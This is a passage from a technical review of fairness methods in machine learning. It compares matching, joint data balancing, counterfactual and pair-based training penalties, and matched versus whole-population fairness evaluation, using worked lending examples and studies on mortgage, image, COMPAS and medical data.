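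Lewis-Faupel and Tenev estimated how strong an omitted factor would have to be to explain the gap in approvals, and concluded that one as closely tied to race and refusals as the credit score would not be enough. The two findings are compatible, because unrecorded risks could explain only part of the gap. Neither study can measure how much of the rest is discrimination. Bhutta and colleagues also point out that earlier discrimination, for instance by employers, may have lowered Black applicants' credit scores. If so, a lender that treats the credit score as a mediator would have a reason not to match on it.

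Elzayn and colleagues' estimate of the refusal gap varied by a factor of more than six, depending on which covariates they adjusted for and which type of model they used.

None of these studies trained a model on matched pairs, so they help to interpret Ghoba and Colaner's pairs but do not repeat the experiment. They also show another weakness of the within-pair gap. If a lender added credit scores to its model and tested it on the same pairs, the gap would probably widen, because paired applicants with different scores would receive different predictions. Yet most lenders would regard the credit score as a legitimate reason to treat borrowers differently.

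### Judging a model by past decisions

Ghoba and Colaner counted a prediction as accurate if it agreed with what the lender had done. By that standard, every model was less accurate for Black applicants. The random forest trained on matched pairs had an AUC of 0.796 for white and 0.756 for Black applicants when predicting approvals. Its typical error in predicting interest rates was 0.686 percentage points for white borrowers and 0.839 for Black borrowers.

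They explain this by saying that the test labels are biased and that a fair model has to give up some accuracy to avoid copying the bias. That cannot be the whole reason, because the random forest that used every feature, including race, did not give up accuracy for fairness, and its AUC was also lower for Black applicants, at 0.762 compared with 0.809. Biased labels may still be responsible, and so may the missing credit scores, if those scores mattered more in decisions about Black applicants.

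An experiment in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024) shows how much biased labels can distort such a comparison. It used real mortgage decisions, in data that included credit scores, and changed randomly chosen approvals of Hispanic applicants to refusals until their refusal rate had doubled. A model trained on the altered decisions, without ethnicity as an input, had an AUC for Hispanic applicants of 0.626 when tested against the altered decisions and 0.765 when the same predictions were tested against the original ones. A low score for one group can therefore result from unfair labels and be a poor measure of the model's quality.

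The experiment also shows that dropping the protected attribute may achieve little. The table gives the refusal rates when each model's cut-off is set so that about 7.2 percent of all applicants are refused, the same share as in the altered data.

| Decisions | Hispanic applicants refused | Other applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 9.5% | 6.2% |
| Altered training data | 19.3% | 6.2% |
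| Model without ethnicity | 17.3% | 6.4% |
| Model averaged over ethnicity | 13.5% | 6.7% |
| Model penalised for group differences | 10.9% | 6.9% |

The model without ethnicity reproduced most of the artificial discrimination. But it gives applicants with the same covariates the same score, so it would show no gap within exactly matched pairs. So although Ghoba and Colaner found that dropping race removed most of the gap, the resulting model could still reject far too many Black applicants.

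The averaged model predicts each applicant's outcome once as Hispanic and once as not Hispanic, then averages the two predictions, weighted by the groups' shares of the population. This is the fixed-weight method from insurance, which makes it the method in the experiment most similar to matching. The averaged model removed more of the bias than dropping ethnicity did, with no loss of accuracy against the original decisions. The penalised model came closest to the original refusal rate for Hispanic applicants but was much worse at identifying which applicants the lenders had originally refused.

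In a second version of the experiment, the artificial refusals applied to everyone in the most heavily Hispanic neighbourhoods. Dropping ethnicity again left many of these refusals in place. Averaging over county as well as ethnicity worked much better, but only because the modeller knew that the discrimination was based on location. The smallest area Ghoba and Colaner matched on was the state, so an applicant's white match may have applied for a house in a neighbourhood that lenders treated differently.

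Elzayn and colleagues judged lenders by repayment instead. Refused applicants have no repayment records, so the researchers looked for people who had sent nearly identical applications to several lenders and borrowed from one. Among those who did not default within two years, Black applicants were 6 percentage points less likely than white applicants to have every application approved. Among those who did default, lenders had approved every application for about 15 percent of each group.

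This suggests that lenders more often turned away Black applicants who would have repaid. But in another test by Elzayn and colleagues, Black borrowers who had been on the borderline of approval defaulted more often than white borrowers who had been, the opposite of what one would expect if lenders had held Black applicants to a higher standard. They suggest that lenders' risk models may underestimate some Black applicants' risk because the models lack relevant information, or that lenders consider more than the risk of default. Their repayment comparison also leaves out anyone whom every lender refused, the people for whom an unfair refusal would have mattered most.

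## When does balanced data produce a fair model?

Ghoba and Colaner's mortgage models still scored matched partners differently after training on balanced data. The effect of balancing depends partly on what the lender balances. Matching makes covariates such as income and debts independent of the protected attribute, so they no longer help to predict race. Joint balancing gives both groups the same approval rate by making the label independent of the protected attribute.

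A file can have either property without the other. The table shows two training files drawn from the 1,050 white and 150 Black applicants in the earlier lending example. For the matched file, the lender pairs every Black applicant with a white applicant in the same income bucket. For the jointly balanced file, it randomly draws 40 approved and 40 refused applicants of each race. The numbers are expected counts, rounded to whole people.

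| | Matched, approved | Matched, refused | Jointly balanced, approved | Jointly balanced, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, high income | 45 | 5 | 37 | 33 |
| White, low income | 80 | 20 | 3 | 7 |
| Black, high income | 40 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Black, low income | 70 | 30 | 25 | 30 |

In the matched file, a third of each group has a high income, but 83 percent of white applicants and 73 percent of Black applicants are approved. In the jointly balanced file, half of each group is approved, but 88 percent of white applicants and 31 percent of Black applicants have high incomes.

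A model that sees only the income bucket also learns different scores from the two files. From the matched file it learns 0.85 and 0.75, and the two groups in that file have the same average score. From the jointly balanced file it learns 0.55 and 0.43, and White applicants in that file average 0.53 while Black applicants average 0.47. Their averages differ even though their labels are perfectly balanced, because income still predicts race.

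If P is the distribution of the original data and Q that of the training file, exact matching gives

Q(X, A, Y) = P(Y | X, A) × Q(X) × Q(A),

while joint balancing gives

Q(X, A, Y) = P(X | A, Y) × P(A) × P(Y).

Matching changes which applicants are in the file but keeps the officers' decision rule, P(Y | X, A). Joint balancing changes that rule while preserving P(X | A, Y), the distribution of finances among approved and refused applicants of each race. In the jointly balanced file above, 60 percent of Black high earners and 53 percent of white high earners are approved, whereas the officers approved white high earners at a higher rate.

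### Joint balancing is not the same as deleting an arrow

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, asked when joint balancing works. They write the balanced distribution as

Q(X, A, Y) = P(X, A, Y) × P(A) P(Y) / P(A, Y).

The fraction is the weight Kamiran and Calders used for reweighing. A lender can apply this weight in training, or get the same effect by dropping records from the larger groups or repeating records from the smaller ones.

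Balancing the label alone does not have this effect and can make the groups less equal in size. Suppose an employer hired a quarter of its applicants, everyone hired was a woman, and a third of the rejected applicants were women. Half of all applicants were then women. If the employer balances the data to include equal numbers of hired and rejected applicants, women make up two thirds of it.

Schrouff and colleagues divide the covariates into three parts: those connected only with the label, those connected only with the protected attribute, and those connected with both, which they call entangled. In wildlife photographs where the label is "polar bear" and the background is treated as the protected attribute, the animal's shape belongs to the first part, the snow to the second, and the colour of the fur to the third. A good model would use only the shape.

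Call the part that is connected only with the label C. Schrouff and colleagues prove that joint balancing succeeds if two conditions hold in the balanced data:

C ⊥ A | Y and E(Y | X) = E(Y | C).

The condition on the left requires that C not differ between the groups among people with the same label. The one on the right requires that the covariates contain no information about the label beyond what C provides. When both conditions hold, the best model for the balanced data has the same average error however strongly the label and the attribute are associated in the data it is used on, and no other model has a lower one. For example, such a bear detector would work as well on grass as on snow. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

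These conditions tend to hold when the label produces the covariates, as the animal in front of a camera produces the pixels, but usually fail when the covariates produce the label. In lending, for example, an officer looks at an applicant's finances and then decides. If officers are stricter with Black applicants, the approved Black applicants will have better finances than the approved white applicants, which violates C ⊥ A | Y.

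Schrouff and colleagues prove that joint balancing does not always delete the arrow from race to the decision while leaving the rest of the causal graph unchanged. An invented example shows why. Half of 100 white applicants and half of 100 Black applicants have low debts. Officers approve all 50 white applicants with low debts and 30 of the 50 with high debts. They approve 30 of the 50 Black applicants with low debts and 10 of the 50 with high debts.

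Joint balancing gives each refused white applicant a weight of 2 and each approved white applicant a weight of 0.75. Every refused white applicant has high debts, so the share of white applicants with low debts falls from 50 to 38 percent. Each refused Black applicant gets a weight of 0.67 and each approved Black applicant a weight of 1.5, which raises the share of Black applicants with low debts from 50 to 58 percent. Debts were unrelated to race in the original file, but after balancing they help to predict it. Deleting the arrow would have left both shares at 50 percent.

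Schrouff and colleagues found the same side effect in a simulation. After balancing, a statistical test detected no association between the label and the attribute (p = 0.34), but it detected a new one between the attribute and a previously unrelated covariate (p < 0.0001). A lender that matched its applicants and then jointly balanced the matched data would therefore undo some of the matching.

### One success and three kinds of trouble

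Schrouff and colleagues tried joint balancing on four tasks that they had partly constructed, so they knew each causal graph. In three tasks, a model had to sort images of handwritten digits into small and large numbers. The researchers covered the top of each image with red or blue noise, whose colour was the attribute. In the fourth task, a model predicted from the text of Amazon reviews whether readers had found them helpful. The attribute was a suffix that the researchers had added to common words such as "the".

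They tested every model on data in which the attribute and the label were unrelated. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the combination of label and attribute for which it is least accurate. The last column gives the size of the equalized-odds violation, where 0 means no violation.

| Task | Training data | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with coloured noise | Unbalanced | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
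| Digits with coloured noise | Jointly balanced | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| Reviews with altered words | Only labels balanced | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Reviews with altered words | Jointly balanced | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Digits with a second confounder | Jointly balanced | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Digits with entangled colour | Jointly balanced | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.55 |

Balancing worked on the plain digits, where both conditions hold. In the unbalanced data, 95 percent of the red images had the same label, and the model learned to rely on the colour. After balancing, the model no longer relied on it, and the researchers could not recover the colour from the model's internal representation any better than by guessing.

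Balancing the reviews made the model fairer, but Schrouff and colleagues conclude that it also reduced accuracy. They compare an accuracy of 0.57 for the balanced model with 0.66 for the unbalanced one, each measured on data like its own training data. That comparison favours the unbalanced model, which could exploit the suffix. They have better evidence from models that they also penalised for giving the two groups different scores. At similar penalty strengths, models trained on the original reviews were more accurate than those trained on the balanced ones, because balancing had made useful parts of the text correlate with the suffix.

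The second confounder was a green cross in one corner of the image. The cross's position was associated with both the label and the colour. The researchers balanced the label against the colour but not against the cross's position, so the model could still use the cross as a shortcut.

In the last task, the colour depended on the label and the attribute together. *Mind the Graph* includes a calculation for this kind of feature, which a lending example can illustrate. A jointly balanced dataset contains 100 approved and 100 refused applicants of each race. Loan officers had invited every white applicant to a second meeting, but only the Black applicants they later approved. Of the 300 people invited, 200 got a loan, so a model that uses only the invitation gives each of them a score of 2/3 and everyone else 0. The average score is 2/3 for white applicants and 1/3 for Black applicants, although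 both groups have the same approval rate.

Which remedy works also depends on the causal graph. A training penalty that pushes the groups towards the same scores among examples with the same label greatly improved worst-group accuracy on the entangled digits. On the digits with the green cross, the same penalty reduced worst-group accuracy to chance, probably because the model then relied on the cross alone.

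#### Blond hair in celebrity photographs

With real photographs, nobody knows the full causal graph. Schrouff and colleagues trained models to detect blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which about half of the women and 7 percent of the men are blond. Joint balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 0.31 to 0.67, still well below the overall accuracy of 0.84. The equalized-odds gap fell from 0.24 to 0.13.

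The researchers then looked for the cause by elimination. Starting from a model already trained on a large image collection raised worst-group accuracy to 0.73 but hardly changed the equalized-odds gap, so a poor internal representation did not seem to be the main problem. Penalising group differences on the original photographs cut the gap to 0.001, but worst-group accuracy fell to 0.15. They infer that there was another confounder, but the evidence is indirect, since they found no strong candidate among the recorded attributes. The penalty experiment also illustrates a weakness of equalized odds, which a model can satisfy by being wrong equally often about both groups.

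### What carries over to matched pairs

The theorems of Schrouff and colleagues concern data in which the label is independent of the protected attribute, which is generally not true of matched data. Matching also avoids the side effect on debts if the lender follows Stuart's advice and hides the labels until the pairs are final. Joint balancing causes that side effect because it selects people by their label. Matching would cause it too if the lender also required both people in a pair to have the same label.

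The problem of a second confounder does also occur in the lending example. When the lender matched only on income and debts but let the model use all three columns, neighbourhood had the same role as the green cross.

Entangled features cause less trouble if the lender can match exactly on every column that the model uses. In the second-meeting example, officers invited every white applicant, so the refused Black applicants would have no white partners and the lender would see that the groups do not overlap. The lender could not match exactly on photographs or free text, because no two people's photographs or texts are identical. It would have to match on a few recorded labels, and everything unrecorded could still differ between the groups.

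*Position* (2026), which calls for more study of how models change during training, argues that making models fairer is still trial and error because no theory predicts what a change in the data will do. Schrouff and colleagues supply part of such a theory, but it depends on a causal graph that users often lack.

### Gender associations in balanced photographs

*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) had already shown how much unrecorded features can matter. The study used two collections of photographs of people: COCO, which labels the objects in each picture, and imSitu, which labels the activity. Models trained on imSitu were known to exaggerate its stereotypes. Women appeared twice as often as men in its cooking pictures, but models predicted cooking three times as often for women as for men.

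Wang and colleagues measured amplification by training a separate program, the attacker, to guess a person's gender from either the correct labels for a picture or the model's predictions, but never from the picture itself. If the predictions reveal more about gender than the labels do, the model has added information about gender. A model's mistakes also obscure this information, so before comparing the two, the researchers added random errors to the correct labels until they were only as accurate as the predictions. Amplification is how much more often the attacker guesses correctly from the predictions than from these altered labels.

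They then dropped pictures until each object or activity appeared about equally often with men and with women.

| Photographs | Gender guessed from correct labels | From labels with random errors | From the model's predictions | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.7% | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 points |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
| imSitu, original | 68.3% | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 points |
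| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 points |

After balancing, gender could be guessed from the correct labels only a little better than by chance, which is right half the time. The models' predictions still revealed a great deal about gender, and amplification did not fall. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models rely on things in the pictures that nobody labelled. For instance, children might often appear in cooking pictures, and more often with women than with men. A model that has learned to connect children with cooking will then predict cooking too often for women, even if it trained on equal numbers of male and female cooks.

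The size of the amplification is less certain than the lack of improvement. The attacker received yes-or-no labels from the dataset but raw numerical scores from the model. The scores carry more information, so some of the measured amplification may come from the format. That would affect the original and balanced data alike. Balancing also shrank the COCO training set from 22,826 pictures to 6,156 and made the model noticeably less accurate.

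Wang and colleagues had more success with adversarial training, in which a second network learns to predict gender from the model's internal representation and the model learns to prevent it. On the original data, this cut amplification from 9.9 to 4.6 points for COCO and from 20.5 to 6.6 for imSitu, with only a small loss of accuracy. Adding balanced data reduced amplification further, to 2.5 and 4.6 points, but accuracy was much lower. So balancing did help once adversarial training had dealt with the unlabelled features.

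More recent work on faces also finds that balance helps only in part. *Fairness Without Labels* (2025) balanced the data using a model's own predictions of gender, because true labels were missing. This raised gender classification accuracy to 79.8 percent and cut the gap between women and men by 44 percent. *Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor, 2025) compared seven models that recognise facial expressions. The two most biased models were built on transformers, though they were often at least as accurate as the others. The study did not test balancing, but its results suggest that the choice of model matters as well as the data.

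### Fair to each person but not to the groups

Photographs can also be used to test directly whether a model that treats counterfactual pairs alike also treats groups alike. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, used an image generator to change the apparent sex of people in CelebA and in another collection of faces, LFW. The generator was meant to alter features such as facial hair and the jawline and leave everything else unchanged. Human reviewers rejected most of the results, leaving 230 edited CelebA photographs and 144 from LFW for testing.

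The researchers trained one model in the ordinary way and another with a penalty on differences within pairs. The penalty is

(1/N) Σ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ′)‖²,

where xᵢ is a photograph, xᵢ′ is its edited version and f is the model's internal representation or raw output. The table shows how often each model changed its answer about blond hair when the researchers edited a person's sex or hair length. It also shows the equalized-odds gap, here the largest difference between women and men with the same true hair colour in how often they received a given answer.

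| Training | Answer changed with sex | Equalized-odds gap | Answer changed with hair length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 47.1 points | 15.3% |
| Pair penalty | 2.5% | 51.0 points | 20.4% |
| Pair penalty with a teacher model | 4.4% | 13.2 points | 10.9% |

The pair penalty made the model much more consistent within pairs but slightly less fair between groups. The same thing happened on LFW, where the equalized-odds gap rose from 7.7 to 8.7 points.

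Jung and colleagues attribute this to hair length, which is correlated with sex but not caused by the features they edited. Both pictures in a pair show the same hair, so the penalty doesn't stop the model from using hair length. A model that can no longer rely on a beard may rely more on hair length. They prove that a counterfactually fair model's group gap cannot exceed a limit that depends on how much its answers depend on such a feature. The limit shows only that a large gap is possible, but the last column of the table fits their explanation.

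The remedy adds a teacher, an ordinary model that the new model learns to imitate. For each pair, the new model is trained to bring its representations of both pictures close to the average of the teacher's two representations. This works because the teacher depended less on hair length than the pair-penalised model did. Overall accuracy fell from 95.5 to 93.1 percent.

Earlier studies of tabular data found that counterfactual fairness could also produce group fairness. Jung and colleagues argue that photographs differ because visible signs of sex are correlated with many features they do not cause. But some loan data has the same structure. In the lending graph, age is associated with race but not caused by it. A Black applicant and her computed white counterfactual are therefore the same age, so penalising differences in how the model treats them would not discourage it from using age.

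### Penalising differences during training

A model that doesn't use race already gives exactly matched partners the same score, so penalizing differences between their scores would have no effect. To change the model, the lender has to compare people whose covariates differ.

#### Comparing people with the same propensity score

Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou (2020), in *Counterfactual fairness: removing direct effects through regularization*, did this with propensity scores. They worked at Experian, a credit-reporting company, and wanted to keep a model from learning the direct effect of the protected attribute, meaning the difference in outcomes between groups whose legitimate covariates are the same. They form no individual pairs. In the lending example, their method has four steps:

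1. Estimate each applicant's propensity score b.
2. Fit a regression of the recorded decisions on b and race, then average the Black and white lines to get a "fair" target.
3. At each round of training, fit the same kind of regression to the model's current scores.
4. Penalise the model if its scores differ by race at the same b, or if they change more steeply with b than the fair target does.

The complete training objective is (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × penalty, where λ sets the weight given to fairness. The lender needs applicants' race to train the model but not to score new applicants.

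If the propensity score is right, a model without race already gives Black and white applicants with the same b the same average score, so the comparison by race at the same b has little to correct. The correction comes from the limit on how steeply the score changes with b. In the two-bucket example, b is 0.05 for high earners and 0.50 for low earners. The model trained on everyone scores the buckets 14.5 points apart, a slope of −0.145 / 0.45 = −0.32. Among applicants of the same race, officers' approval rates were 10 points apart, so the fair target has a slope of −0.22. A strong penalty would bring the model to that slope, giving the same 10-point difference as training on matched pairs, without discarding anyone.

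Di Stefano and colleagues tested the method with logistic regression and with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. On artificial data, the model's weights on pure proxies shrank towards zero, as they should. The table shows the results on real data as λ rose from 0 to 0.975. The protected attribute was sex in the Adult census data and age (over or under 50) in the credit data, which covered about 72,000 customers.

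| Data and model | Gap in favourable predictions | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, XGBoost | 0.10 to 0.06 | Accuracy 0.85 to 0.83 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.09 to 0.07 | Accuracy 0.82 to 0.81 |
| Credit, XGBoost | 0.28 to 0.09 | Precision 0.96 to 0.89 |
| Credit, logistic regression | 0.05 to 0.04 | Precision 0.86 to 0.85 |

Precision here is the share of approved customers who did not default. For XGBoost, the share who defaulted rose from 4 to 11 percent, which might be expensive for a lender. The plain logistic regression had a smaller gap than the penalised XGBoost model, but its precision was lower.

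#### Pairing whole groups

Kim, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Through Matching*, turn the within-pair gap itself into a training penalty. Their pairs cover both groups in full, so nobody drops out for lack of a similar partner. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw equal numbers of people at random from each group.
2. Pair them so that the total squared distance between partners' covariates is as small as possible. Mathematicians call this an optimal transport problem.
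3. Compute the prediction error, and add λ times the average absolute difference between partners' predictions.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the total.

Kim and colleagues prove that if the average absolute difference between paired predictions is at most δ, the two groups' average predictions also differ by at most δ. Each side of the pairs contains one whole group, so the difference between the groups' averages equals the average signed difference within pairs, which can't exceed the average absolute difference. A small penalty therefore guarantees approximate demographic parity of the average scores.

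The guarantee holds for any pairing of the complete groups, even one that matches the richest members of one group with the poorest of the other. Kim and colleagues choose the closest partners because a model can satisfy demographic parity overall while treating particular subgroups very unequally. Close partners are more likely to belong to the same subgroup, so treating them alike also protects people within that subgroup.

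In a linear causal model with normally distributed background factors, a person's optimal partner has exactly the same covariates as their computed counterfactual. If the background factors in Reed's equations were normally distributed, her partner would earn $85,000 and have a debt ratio of 30 percent, the same as her computed counterfactual.

The experiments used four standard datasets, with a penalty strong enough to reach a chosen level of demographic parity. On most of them, *Fairness Through Matching* was about as accurate as the best of three competing methods but did not beat it. Its advantage was in subgroups. In data from the Dutch census, with the overall gap between the sexes held at 0.12 for every method, the gap in average predictions was:

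| Method | Married people | Unmarried people |
|---|---|---|
| *Fairness Through Matching* | 0.152 | 0.036 |
| Penalty on the difference in group averages | 0.164 | 0.062 |
| Constrained optimisation | 0.182 | 0.045 |
| Adversarial training | 0.187 | 0.098 |

Kim and colleagues also tried a version that prefers partners with the same label. On the Adult data, at a demographic-parity gap of 0.054, it raised accuracy from 0.826 to 0.830 and lowered the equalized-odds gap from 0.027 to 0.020. The gains were small, and the partners had less similar covariates.

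In the lending example, 90 percent of white applicants and 33 percent of Black applicants have high incomes. Any pairing of the complete groups must therefore match a low-income Black applicant with a high-income white applicant in at least 57 percent of pairs. Driving the penalty to zero means giving both applicants in each of these pairs the same score. The model can do this by ignoring income or by using race to score Black applicants higher than white applicants with the same income. Kim and colleagues allow the second option because their model takes the protected attribute as an input. A lender that considers income a legitimate reason for different scores would not want either result.

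## Should fairness be measured on matched people or on everyone?

After training a model, a lender has to decide whom to include when testing its fairness. Ghoba and Colaner tested their model only on matched pairs, but most group fairness measures cover everyone, so the same model can pass one test and fail the other.

The two-bucket lending example has 1,050 white and 150 Black applicants. Suppose that 90 percent of people with high incomes and 60 percent of people with low incomes would repay a loan, whatever their race. A model learns these rates correctly, and the lender approves everyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above 80 percent, which means everyone with a high income. Among the people who would repay, 93 percent of white applicants and 43 percent of Black applicants get a loan, which is a large violation of equalized odds. But if an auditor compares the Black applicants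 with 150 white applicants who have the same incomes, the figure is 43 percent for both groups.

An auditor who prefers the matched comparison can say that the model is accurate and treats people with equal incomes alike. Another who prefers to test on everyone can reply that the lender turns away 57 percent of Black applicants who would repay and only 7 percent of white applicants who would.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) partly support the first auditor in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They show that even the best possible model will generally perform differently across groups whose covariates differ, so unequal performance is unreliable evidence of unfairness.

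The matched comparison can also miss a model's errors. If repayment depends only on the recorded covariates, any model that uses only those covariates will perform equally well for both groups once the auditor controls for them, however badly it fits. Suppose low-income people would repay 85 percent of the time, but the model still scores them at 60 percent. The lender then wrongly refuses all low-income applicants, who make up two thirds of the Black applicants and a tenth of the white ones. The matched comparison shows no gap, because the mistake affects both races equally at any given income. The test on everyone shows a large gap, but it showed one when the model was accurate too. To find the fault, the lender has to compare the scores with actual repayment rates.

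A gap between matched people doesn't prove the model is faulty either. If the file lacks credit scores, race may help predict repayment even among people with the same recorded finances. The best model without race will then make different errors for the two groups. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend reporting ordinary group results alongside results that control for covariates, and stating the causal assumptions behind both. They control for covariates by weighting people instead of discarding them.

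### Comparing counterparts

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) use a simulation in *Counterpart Fairness* to argue for measuring fairness on matched people. They created a group of 150 people and a group of 1,050. In each group, 50 people had a counterpart in the other group, and the rest resembled no one in it. An ordinary model's rate of positive predictions differed by 44.5 percentage points between the whole groups, but by only 3.8 points between the counterparts.

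The researchers then raised the smaller group's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.85 to bring the overall rates together. The overall gap fell to 6.5 points, so the correction would have looked like a success if fairness had been measured on everyone. But the gap between counterparts rose to 70.8 points, because nearly all the smaller group's counterparts with a positive prediction lost it.

Their method, CFair, first finds people with similar propensity scores, then uses a distance measure learned from the data to choose one partner for each person. A paired statistical test checks whether the model consistently favours one group, even by a small amount. They applied it to two random forests. One predicted which of 10,244 intensive-care patients with sepsis needed help with breathing. The other used COMPAS records from Florida to predict which of 8,732 defendants would be arrested again. The table shows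 the difference between Black and white people's average predictions.

| Data | Everyone | Counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis patients | 3.5 points | 5.8 points |
| COMPAS defendants | 27.5 points | 44.2 points |

Wang and colleagues conclude that including everyone had made bias against similar people harder to detect. But the 44-point gap on COMPAS is hard to accept at face value, because a model should score two nearly identical defendants nearly alike unless it uses race. A gap that large suggests that the matched defendants still differed in something that affected the predictions. The accuracy figures for matched, unmatched and all defendants also imply that only about one Black defendant in nine had a match.

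The researchers left out two other datasets, the Adult census data and a German credit file, because a random forest could predict race or sex in them perfectly, which they took to mean that the groups did not overlap. But a random forest can memorise its training records, which would make two groups look more separate than they are. In the COMPAS data, a random forest scored 0.97 at predicting race, where 1 is perfect, while a logistic regression scored only 0.63. The number of people who count as comparable can therefore depend heavily on the choice of propensity model.

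### Matched defendants in the COMPAS records

Another study of the COMPAS records found that matching narrowed the gaps. It tested a proposed solution to a well-known conflict between fairness criteria, using the commercial tool's own risk scores instead of a newly trained model.

Equalized odds conflicts with predictive parity, which requires that a positive prediction be equally likely to be correct in each group. If the groups have different rates of the outcome and the predictions are imperfect, no model can satisfy both. In the repayment example, everyone the lender approves has a high income, so 90 percent of approved applicants in each group repay. Predictive parity therefore holds, but equalized odds fails by 50 points. Among the matched applicants, both criteria hold. Beigang (2023) argues in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness* that matching can resolve the conflict in this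 way.

Honenberger, Ola and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, tried this in practice. They divided the defendants charged with battery into 18 subgroups by sex, age and number of prior offences, then deleted records at random until each subgroup contained equal numbers of Black and white people. For theft, they added randomly chosen records to the smaller side instead. The table shows three gaps in percentage points:

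- The false positive gap is how much more often the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as likely to reoffend.
- The false negative gap is how much more often it wrongly rated white defendants as unlikely to reoffend.
- The predictive parity gap is the difference in how often a prediction of reoffending came true.

| Records | Number | False positive gap | False negative gap | Predictive parity gap |
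|---|---|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 8,732 | 22.4 | 20.0 | 5.1 |
| Battery, unmatched | 1,366 | 16.1 | 19.7 | 8.2 |
| Battery, matched | 1,052 | 11.1 | 13.4 | 4.5 |
| Theft, unmatched | 1,105 | 16.4 | 13.2 | 3.5 |
| Theft, matched | 1,458 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 4.0 |

Matching cut the error gaps by about a third for battery and a little over 40 percent for theft, but the remaining gaps still disadvantaged Black defendants. Honenberger and colleagues therefore consider the finding of unequal error rates more robust than before, even if the original figures were too high. The two criteria also came closer to agreeing, though less than the theory predicts for perfectly matched groups.

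The researchers say they can't tell how much of the reduction comes from a better comparison and how much from bias in the matching. The smallest false positive gap, 8.4 points, came from 1,000 pairs matched exactly on sex, age, prior convictions and charge. Only 20 percent of the people in those pairs had more than one prior offence, compared with 51 percent of all defendants, and some records appeared seven times. They advise against using this set because it is so unlike the original data.

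Prior offences are also a doubtful basis for matching. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people, a Black defendant with two prior charges may have broken the law no more often than a white defendant with one. Matching on the number of charges would treat the Black defendant as a higher risk, and so understate the unfairness.

### When the matching decides the result

Peng and colleagues report the most favourable results for matched people. They trained models on six datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, and split each test set into people with and without a match. In Adult, 19 percent of the test set had a match, whether the protected attribute was sex or race.

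| Adult test data | Accuracy | Gap in favourable predictions | Gap in true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By sex, everyone | 83% | 19 points | 23 points |
| By sex, matched | 91% | 0 points | 3 points |
| By race, everyone | 83% | 8 points | 7 points |
| By race, matched | 89% | 0 points | 1 point |

The gap in favourable predictions fell to zero in all eight comparisons across the six datasets. Peng and colleagues infer that matched people do not suffer discrimination and that unmatched people are more likely to.

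A result this uniform may come from the matching itself. A propensity model normally predicts the protected attribute, but the paper's algorithm, as printed, trains its scoring model on the label. In the Adult data, it would therefore match a man and a woman with similar predicted chances of a high income. If the researchers chose people for having similar predictions, we would expect the two groups to receive favourable predictions equally often. The gap in true positive rates is better evidence because it also depends on people's actual labels. It shrank in seven of the eight comparisons and grew in the other.

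The paper's remedy, FairMatch, adjusts cut-offs after training and leaves the model unchanged. It keeps the usual cut-off for matched people and searches for separate cut-offs for the two groups of unmatched people, aiming to make the groups' scores statistically hard to tell apart while moving the cut-offs as little as possible. For race in the COMPAS data, FairMatch reduced a logistic regression's gap in favourable predictions from 20 percentage points to 3, while accuracy fell from 66 to 65 percent. For age in data from a Portuguese bank, that gap stayed at 11 points and accuracy fell from 90 to 85 percent, though the gap in true positive rates narrowed from 17 points to 6.

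Having no match is weak evidence that someone is a victim of discrimination. In the lending example, the 900 people without a match were all white applicants with high incomes. FairMatch would also require a lender to know each new applicant's race and apply a different cut-off to each group, which US lending law may forbid.

### A gap that disappears can still reflect unequal care

In *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026) investigated a model that performed better for a minority that made up little of its training data, the opposite of what researchers usually expect. The model predicted which surgery patients in Michigan would still be filling opioid prescriptions months later. Fewer than 5 percent of the 24,040 patients were Black, yet the model's AUC was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for white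 patients. A second model, for patients who had not recently used opioids, had an AUC of 0.71 for Black patients and 0.59 for white patients, though that difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers then used propensity scores to match each Black patient in the test data to one or two white patients. The first model's AUC for white patients rose to 0.88 with one match per Black patient and to 0.89 with two. This narrowed the difference between the races from 7 points to 4 or 5. The remaining difference was not statistically significant, partly because the test now included far fewer white patients. Training new models on matched data also narrowed the difference.

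The AUC depends on how much patients' risks vary as well as on how good the model is. Suppose everyone in one group has a 20 percent risk, while in another group half the people have a 2 percent risk and half have a 38 percent risk. Even a model that predicts each person's risk exactly has an AUC of only 0.5 in the first group, because it gives everyone the same score. In the second group its AUC is 0.78. The Black patients in Michigan varied more than the white patients in their predicted risk, other illnesses and neighbourhood disadvantage. Matching selected white patients with a similar mix of these characteristics, and they were also easier to rank.

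So the gap came at least partly from differences between the patients, but those differences may result from unfair treatment. Suppose clinics treat white patients' chronic pain early and leave some Black patients' pain untreated for years. The Black patients who arrive for surgery will then range from healthy to severely ill, which makes them easy for a model to rank. Matching on pain and illness will narrow the gap in AUC, even though the clinics treated patients just as unfairly. Ladhania and colleagues point out that patients would be better off in a group with uniformly low risk and a low AUC.

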